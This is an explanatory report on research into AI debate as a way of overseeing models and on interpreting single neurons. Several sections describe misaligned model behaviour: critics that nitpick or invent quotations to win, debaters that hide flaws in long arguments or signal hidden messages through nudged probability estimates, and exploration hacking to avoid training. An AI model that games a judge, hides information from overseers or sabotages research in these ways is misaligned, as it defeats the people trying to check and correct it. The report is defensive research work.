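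In the mathematics experiment, a critic with no word limit learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain subtle errors. They think training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some such way. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick them, because the reward favoured objecting. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. The solver still became more accurate, so debate can improve answers without making every participant honest. In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics problems, solvers also improved while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

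### Cooperation instead of debate

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed removing the contest. Two advisers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then judges the result. The researchers tested this on three sets of expert-level questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right.

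Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method, 57.0% when they only read the two advisers' separate arguments, and 49.2% with debate. Picking an adviser at random would have scored 50%, so debate did not help these weak judges decide whom to believe.

These figures seriously challenge debate as a way of helping weak judges, but they support the cooperative method less than they seem to. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on, so in effect the advisers decided the answer. The stronger adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on its own. With two stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the advisers were generally reliable and followed their instructions, and acknowledged that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both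 methods. Debate was designed for advisers who might not be honest, so a method that assumes their good faith cannot replace it where that good faith is in doubt.

### Honest debaters with other aims

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) argues that debate would not be safe even if truth did win. Many sets of true statements can support the same correct verdict, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a medicine is safe might pick evidence that also makes a competitor's product look dangerous. The judge would reach the right verdict on the medicine but come away with a slanted view of the competitor's product.

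In their model, Φ measures a debater's success at its official task and Ψ its success at a hidden aim. The debater considers only strategies whose expected Φ is at least an acceptable level γ, and among those picks the one with the highest expected value of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight it gives the hidden aim. If several strategies do equally well at the task, the debater can choose the one that best serves the hidden aim.

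Holland and colleagues studied this objection in a form of debate with complexity-theoretic guarantees. At each step a debater states a probability, and an opponent can challenge it, but the judge penalises only errors above a set tolerance. A debater can therefore nudge its estimates up or down to signal the answer to an unrelated question. Each nudge reveals a small amount of information, which grows with the square of the nudge's size, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for small errors that persist over many rounds, which leaves less room for signalling but gives the judge more work. Holland and colleagues proved that this signalling strategy exists, but nobody has yet shown that training leads language models to adopt it.

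### Which questions debate helps with

Experiments have answered the objection for some questions. Debate helps when debaters can show a judge evidence that the judge lacks and neither side can fake. In mathematics, code and logic, it can also help a judge who sees the whole problem, as long as the critic is better than the judge at finding errors and the judge checks the criticism. It helps much less with expert questions where the judge can't check either side. Nobody can score a judge's accuracy in the same way on moral questions or others with no agreed answer. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

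Most researchers now take the objection into account in their work. For instance, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out the further research needed to make debate work. Word limits and voting partly address the objection, but neither has yet passed a test on the questions debate was invented for, whose answers people cannot check by any other means.

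## The objection that a debater can hide a flaw in a long argument

Even with better judges, a dishonest debater can defend a false answer with an argument so long that nobody is likely to reach its one bad step. The honest opponent knows that the answer is false but can't say where the argument goes wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, came across this while their team was testing debate with people. *Debate update*, which they published in December 2020, called it the obfuscated arguments problem and reported that they had no fix for it. Christiano had helped to invent debate, so this objection, like the one about persuasion, came from the proposal's own supporters.

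### Debates about physics

The team's debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew less physics than they did. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and who got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would need the debate to judge the answer.

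Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some dodged questions or steered the discussion away from their weak points. The new rules required both sides to state a set of claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Other debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the opponent can counter this through cross-examination, by questioning a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. In the human experiments, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

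Under these rules, an argument is a tree in which each claim splits into smaller claims. The debate follows one branch down to a claim simple enough for the judge to assess. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters would steer the debate towards any flaw, so that a judge could trust an enormous argument after seeing a single path through it. This requires the honest debater to know which branch contains the flaw.

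### Why an honest debater may not find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that it has prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number X, and splits the argument into two parts, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it.

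At least one part of the dishonest argument must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to find a factor by narrowing the range about a thousand times, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the fast test works. If the judge checks steps at random, every step of the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step of the dishonest one. Telling the two apart can therefore take nearly as much work as reading everything.

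Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that an error in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Their example from formal logic shows how to build such an argument for any false claim F. The statement A ⇒ F means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. To defend A, the debater picks another even-chance statement, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. A third statement, C, splits A ⇒ F in the same way. Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and a debater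 who picks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

The recipe also works in ordinary language. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats this with another subclaim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

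An expert may still sense that something is wrong, but experts often rely on concepts and instincts formed over many earlier problems, which an argument for a layperson can't use. A judge can't check a reason like "this approach feels messy". Honest arguments don't look much tidier. One that the team drew up had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

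Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might need more computing power than the debaters have. The new finding was that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose. Amplification has the same weakness, because someone can split a question into parts that the assistants don't know how to answer, and the wrong result may look just like a right one.

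The theory behind debate did not account for this problem because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With cross-examination, such debaters could settle questions in NEXP, a class at least as large as PSPACE. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano fell back to a much smaller class, MA, which is roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write down and check. A reader suggested under the post that both sides write out their full arguments in advance, so that the honest debater could quote the faulty passage. The reply was that this works only when the whole argument is short enough to write out.

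### Writing out every step

Three years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned much the same idea into a set of theorems. In the basic version, the first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the second points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. The honest debater always has a winning strategy that takes little more computation than solving the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

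Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a language model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having lawyers read every draft in full would make training far too expensive, but with this protocol a lawyer would read only a small, fixed number of sentences per contract. The theorems also cover human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next, and the researchers formalised the main result for that case in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

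A dishonest debater can no longer hide a flaw, because every step is written out and is small enough for the honest debater to check. But somebody has to produce all the steps. A model that writes software would have to document how and why each piece of its code works before a reviewer raised any doubt. A model that has learned shortcuts from its training data may reach an answer quickly even when an argument a person could check would be far too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stated this limitation themselves. Their protocol saves human time on arguments that debaters can write out in full, but it does not restore the hope of trusting longer ones.

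### Estimating instead of pointing

In June 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving) presented a way to keep the short path through a large argument without requiring anyone to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named and loses if it was wrong in the other direction, by an amount that depends on the size of the error.

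Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to find the false one. Now Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, Alice is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1. Otherwise, the subclaim is false and Alice loses 0.9. The gains and losses cancel out, so Alice gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw.

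Bob could abuse this rule by being slightly too pessimistic about everything. If a true claim depends on ten subclaims that all have to hold, and Bob gives each an independent 90% chance of being true, the claim appears only about 35% likely. Each estimate is only ten points too low, so an honest Alice gains little by challenging any of them. To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10, but ρ can be much smaller when the conclusion rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence.

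Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments, but an honest Alice may lose with a true one. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore described stability as necessary for usefulness rather than safety. They used a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann to prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth.

The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it allows mistakes on a few. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* builds Bob's response by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the answers that the debate is meant to find. The proof shows only that a good response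 of limited size exists. That limit includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is over a billion when q is 10, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others), when it should have used the chance of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired it and became co-authors. A footnote in the July 2026 version explains what happened.

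In a reply to the June 2025 announcement, Barnes called the technical work impressive but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. It also did not solve the examples from 2020, Barnes wrote. The original difficulty was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones. If a protocol rejects both kinds, the dishonest debater can't win with a long argument, but the honest debater can no longer use one to defend a true answer. Irving agreed with this assessment. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change, but the July 2026 version kept it.

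Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol on language models. They trained copies of the very small Llama-3.2-1B as prover and estimator on questions about long texts, with larger models in place of the human judge. The debates did not produce truthful reasoning. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but that is hard to conclude from models this small. Before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment also departed from the theory by training the estimator to match the judge's answers instead of rewarding it through the game. The theory shows that honest play is an equilibrium but not that ordinary training will find it, and the experiment does illustrate that gap.

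### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a third protocol, which handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee. Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, but now also says which are true. If her argument depends too delicately on individual subclaims, Bob can demonstrate this and win at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that the rules prescribe, and the debate continues on that one.

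In the main example, an AI system has written a social science research paper and has to defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. In general, she must be lying about at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. Bob can check one of the papers she named at random, without any idea of where the lies are, and catch a lie with a probability of at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

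Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single lie is enough to reverse the majority, and checking one of those papers at random would find it only one time in 50. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, Bob can instead point out that the claim is too delicate, and Alice loses. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument made of many uncertain human judgements deserves suspicion if one mistake could overturn it.

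They measure how delicate an argument is by its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm must make. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight, over all the subclaims, that meets this condition. In the two-thirds example, overturning the majority means reversing at least a quarter of the supporting papers. Spreading a total weight of 4 evenly over those papers gives each quarter of them a weight of 1, and no smaller total would work, so the sensitivity is 4. (With exactly 66 papers out of 99, it is 66/17, or about 3.9.) When Alice claims only 50 of 99, reversing any one of the 50 papers overturns the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

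Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her lies would overturn it, so the lies have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ. This is the same ρ as in the stability condition, since the two definitions are equivalent.

Whether a paper is correct may also be hard to judge, so Alice has to split that claim too, and a person judges only the last subclaim. Suppose the debate has a depth of d = 3, and Alice splits the claim at each level into 99 subclaims with a sensitivity of 4. A single debate then has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a lying Alice. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses, so the debate can be repeated and a single loss is enough to reject the answer. If Alice is lying, 300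 independent debates have an above 99% chance of catching her. Examining the full tree would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims.

This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable than under prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, but they have not tested it on language models. The honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly and find a robust way to split the question. An AI system that knows an answer only by intuition may be unable to do either.

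### What no debate can do

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is about as efficient as any protocol of its kind can be. The proof assumes that debaters and judges can ask what a person would say about a question but cannot inspect how the person reaches the answer. If every step of an argument of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that reliably catches errors has to ask on the order of ρᵈ such questions. For a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, a method needs at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time.

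A checker who asks too few questions must leave some possible answers unchecked, including a set that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. The checker would then almost always see the same evidence whether the conclusion was true or false. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. The limit applies to the total work, including the judgements Bob has to predict, and not just to the time of human judges. Doubly-efficient debate can need only a single human judgement, but its debaters still have to work through the full argument.

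So part of the 2020 objection still stands. If a true answer has only long, fragile arguments in its favour, debate cannot efficiently distinguish it from a false one. A proof in which all 99 steps must hold has a sensitivity of 99, and with three levels of such steps the figure for the work required is back to 970,299. In mathematics, debaters may be able to avoid this problem by submitting formal proofs for a computer to check, but much expert knowledge cannot be checked this way. In the terms used here, theorists repaired debate for questions with plenty of overlapping evidence and absorbed the objection for the rest.

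Removing Bob, the opposing debater, does not help much. A 2026 protocol by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi uses a single AI system, but it assumes either that the result survives a small share of wrong judgements or that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Li and colleagues note that the first assumption is a special case of low sensitivity. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, avoid both assumptions by having whoever makes each judgement sign it cryptographically. A checker can then verify a long argument quickly, but people would first have to make and sign every judgement in it, which is the work that debate should save.

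The lower bound leaves some room for better protocols. Some of the strongest results about checking proofs depend on access to the inner workings of whatever answers the questions, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computing power. Barnes had suggested a related protocol in 2025, which would recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough that they would have found any flaw. It would distinguish the proof of the primality test from the false argument about RSA-2048, but nobody has yet designed such a protocol.

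The remaining problem matters more if true answers often lack sturdy arguments, but there is little evidence about how often they do. Barnes thought it possible that the 2020 debaters had chosen poor tactics and could have used more independent lines of evidence, and plausible that the recipe for obfuscated arguments fails for many claims. Irving said that few researchers had looked into the problem because later experiments had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a particular other theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge cannot. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

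### A safety case built on debate

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI system trained through debate. They had prover-estimator debate in mind but meant the structure to work with other protocols.

The system in the sketch does AI research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection. Each run lasts perhaps 12 hours and replaces one or two weeks of human work. At the end of each run, the system sends out a report and the company resets the data centre. A separate copy of the system, which cannot run code, discusses ideas with the staff.

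The case for safety has four parts: training has made the system good at the debate game, a system that is good at the game gives mostly correct answers, it continues to do so in use, and its remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. The obfuscated arguments problem threatens the second part. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which people judge every branch of every possible argument. Debate should reach the same verdicts with a fraction of the work, unless obfuscated arguments win.

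Even if that problem is solved, the second part requires stable arguments and human judges who don't make serious systematic errors. If an argument is unstable, the system gets no answer approved, which is safe but unhelpful. This could happen often in AI research, because researchers rely on intuitions about which ideas are promising, and these are hard to defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be among the hardest requirements to meet. They also worried about reports that are accurate but subtly misleading, a possibility Holland and colleagues later analysed.

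The first part has a different weakness, called exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what a system tries, so a system might avoid certain strategies to keep them from being reinforced. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues listed several ideas for ruling this out, such as training another model to predict how much reward the debater is passing up, but said that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

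For the third part, the company keeps running debates on the system's answers and actions during use and retraining it on the results. The fourth part requires low stakes, meaning that a few errors cannot do great harm. If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and debate keeps its error rate to 1%, about ten of those actions can be expected to be bad. The argument then works only if sabotage would take many more than ten bad actions and separate runs cannot coordinate. As a further safeguard, a version of the system trained to check reports debates each report several times, and the company uses a report only if it passes every time.

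Buhl and colleagues concluded that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that it does not cover settings where a few errors could be catastrophic. The 2026 protocol strengthens the second part of their argument, since its guarantee applies to every question for which a sturdy argument exists. It does not address exploration hacking, because making honesty the best strategy has no effect on a system that avoids trying honesty.

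## The objection that single neurons cannot be understood, accepted for years and reopened in 2026

Debate supervises an AI system through the arguments it makes, while mechanistic interpretability studies the network that produces them. Researchers in the field first planned to study that network one neuron at a time. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes on a single number, its activation. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could label them all and work out how they combine. Around 2020, researchers pursuing this plan reported neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and most of the field stopped trying to interpret neurons directly.

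### Cat faces and car fronts

The plan had worked well at first on image networks. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a method that compares the parts of an image where a neuron is most active with the parts that a separate program has marked as, say, fur. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or about 0.67. Many neurons in later layers were "object detectors" for things like planes, heads and fur, and the more interpretable neurons mattered more when the network classified scenes.

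Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, went further with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. In *Zoom In* (2020), they traced how simple detectors feed into more complex ones, such as window and wheel detectors feeding into a car detector. But one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the network's last layer, hardly any neurons were easy to interpret.

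Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, are a problem for anyone who wants to use interpretability for safety. If a neuron fires for both cats and cars, an inspector who sees it fire can't tell which the network has detected, and switching it off to remove one ability may damage the other.

### Superposition

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as the presence of fur. The activations of a layer give a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still fit in three features by placing them 120 degrees apart:

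v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the current point with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The network can remove the two false readings by setting negative numbers to zero, as many networks already do. If the first two features are present together, they interfere, and each has a reading of 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out, and every reading is 0.

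This arrangement works well when features are rare. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, another is present alongside it only about 2% of the time. But neither neuron represents a single feature. The first has an activation of 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for either of the others, while the second responds to the second and third features with opposite signs. A layer with thousands of neurons has a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so it could store many more features with much less interference. Which features share a neuron would then be nearly arbitrary, and labelling neurons would explain little.

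### A second network to untangle the first

The field absorbed the objection by changing what it studied. Researchers began to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features. It turns a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry in f has its own direction, and together these directions make up the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

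‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example with three features, the second feature alone produces the point (−1/2, √3/2). Describing that point along the two neurons' own axes would add 1/2 + √3/2, or about 1.37, to the sum in the second term. A dictionary entry of length 1 that points the same way as the feature adds only 1. Training therefore favours entries that match the real features, if the network has such features.

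In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a small, single-layer language model and, according to DeepScience's *Mechanistic interpretability 2026*, extracted roughly 15,000 features. Some researchers kept studying neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could each use only k neurons, and varied k to see how many neurons it takes to detect a given feature. They concluded that early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, but middle layers seem to have some neurons dedicated to a single feature.

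A researcher who studies one of these dictionaries is studying only an approximation of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activity of just one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who also works on sparse autoencoders, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the tool could still be useful but said that nobody knew how to measure its quality. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that Nanda's team later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the tool did worse than simpler classifiers at detecting harmful requests.

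### Explanations that look right and are false

A related objection applies to both neurons and dictionaries. Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the examples that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, a Google language model, and found that a neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. They called this an interpretability illusion and found that it also affected combinations of neurons. Part of the cause was that each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so the top examples may share something other than what the neuron detects. They advised researchers to test explanations on more than one dataset.

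Experiments on the network's internals can mislead too. In a method called activation patching, researchers copy part of a network's internal activity from one input to another and see whether the output changes to match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that the output can change for the wrong reason. Suppose a network copies its input into units A and C, unit B is always zero, and the output is 2B + C. The output then normally equals C, and A has no effect on it. For an input of 1, the units (A, B, C) are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. A researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the activity along the direction that combines A and B equally with its value from the run on 5. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher might conclude that the network stores its input in A and B, but the output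 changed only because the patch gave B a nonzero value, which it never has when the network runs normally.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that everyone considers good. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues had shown a case where earlier knowledge of the circuit confirmed the result, and they had not called for an end to patching. Both sides agreed that the illusion can occur, but they disagreed about how often it does in practice.

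*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of a more basic kind of false positive. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

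### The classic evidence, looked at again

Early in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a language model's activity with neurons is as sparse as describing it with autoencoder features. They used the neuron description to trace circuits, the groups of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour, without training a second network.

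The larger challenge came in October from Nick Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In* and helped make the objection famous, and who now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 had misled the field. MIT Technology Review, in a report summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), described the new interpretation of the famous neuron, that it detects a V shape common to cats and cars. That would make the neuron coherent, although anyone who saw it fire would still need other neurons to tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

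*Zoom In* had also shown a car feature apparently spreading into several dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

The essay reports the results of retraining InceptionV1 with later design improvements meant to help deep networks learn. With the model's size and training data unchanged, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind, whereas superposition would predict neurons that respond to unrelated things.

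This is strong evidence that a network short of neurons can still be readable. But researchers first raised the objection about a different network, whose design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. In this report's terms, the result for the last layer is closer to a repair than to a rebuttal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* also changes the network instead of decoding it afterwards, by training sparse models in which small, separate circuits carry out simple behaviours.

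Cammarata offers a looser estimate for ordinary language models, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new functions develop from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

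In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure and the essay's 90% come from different models, tools and standards, so the gap between them does not measure how much more interpretable networks have become. The essay includes the caveat that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job for a neuron and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

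### Pruning, predicting and steering

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This matters for polysemanticity because a neuron's hard-to-explain responses are often weak.

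They then grouped each neuron's activations by the role they played in the surrounding circuits. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the test was easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone. The simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

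Jasmine Shone, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic, published two posts later that month. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), focuses on what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. Whatever the input, a neuron in a language model adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, even though it makes the same contribution each time. An automated description based on its inputs didn't mention "John".

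Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it gives a reason why that observation may matter less. A neuron could still push towards one idea when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and a count of concepts added at the same moment would miss that. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

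The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar passages. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Neurons need no labelled examples, so they may be most useful when nobody has collected any.

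Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the two researchers tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that they tested 23 models trained to forget hacking knowledge. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the suppressed answers. This is better evidence for the value of neurons than a readable label is, because the researchers changed particular neurons and the predicted knowledge came back.

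### Readable parts and unexplained behaviour

Several researchers doubted that readable neurons would explain much about complex behaviour. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the October essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. All three responded before Goodfire published its measurements. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

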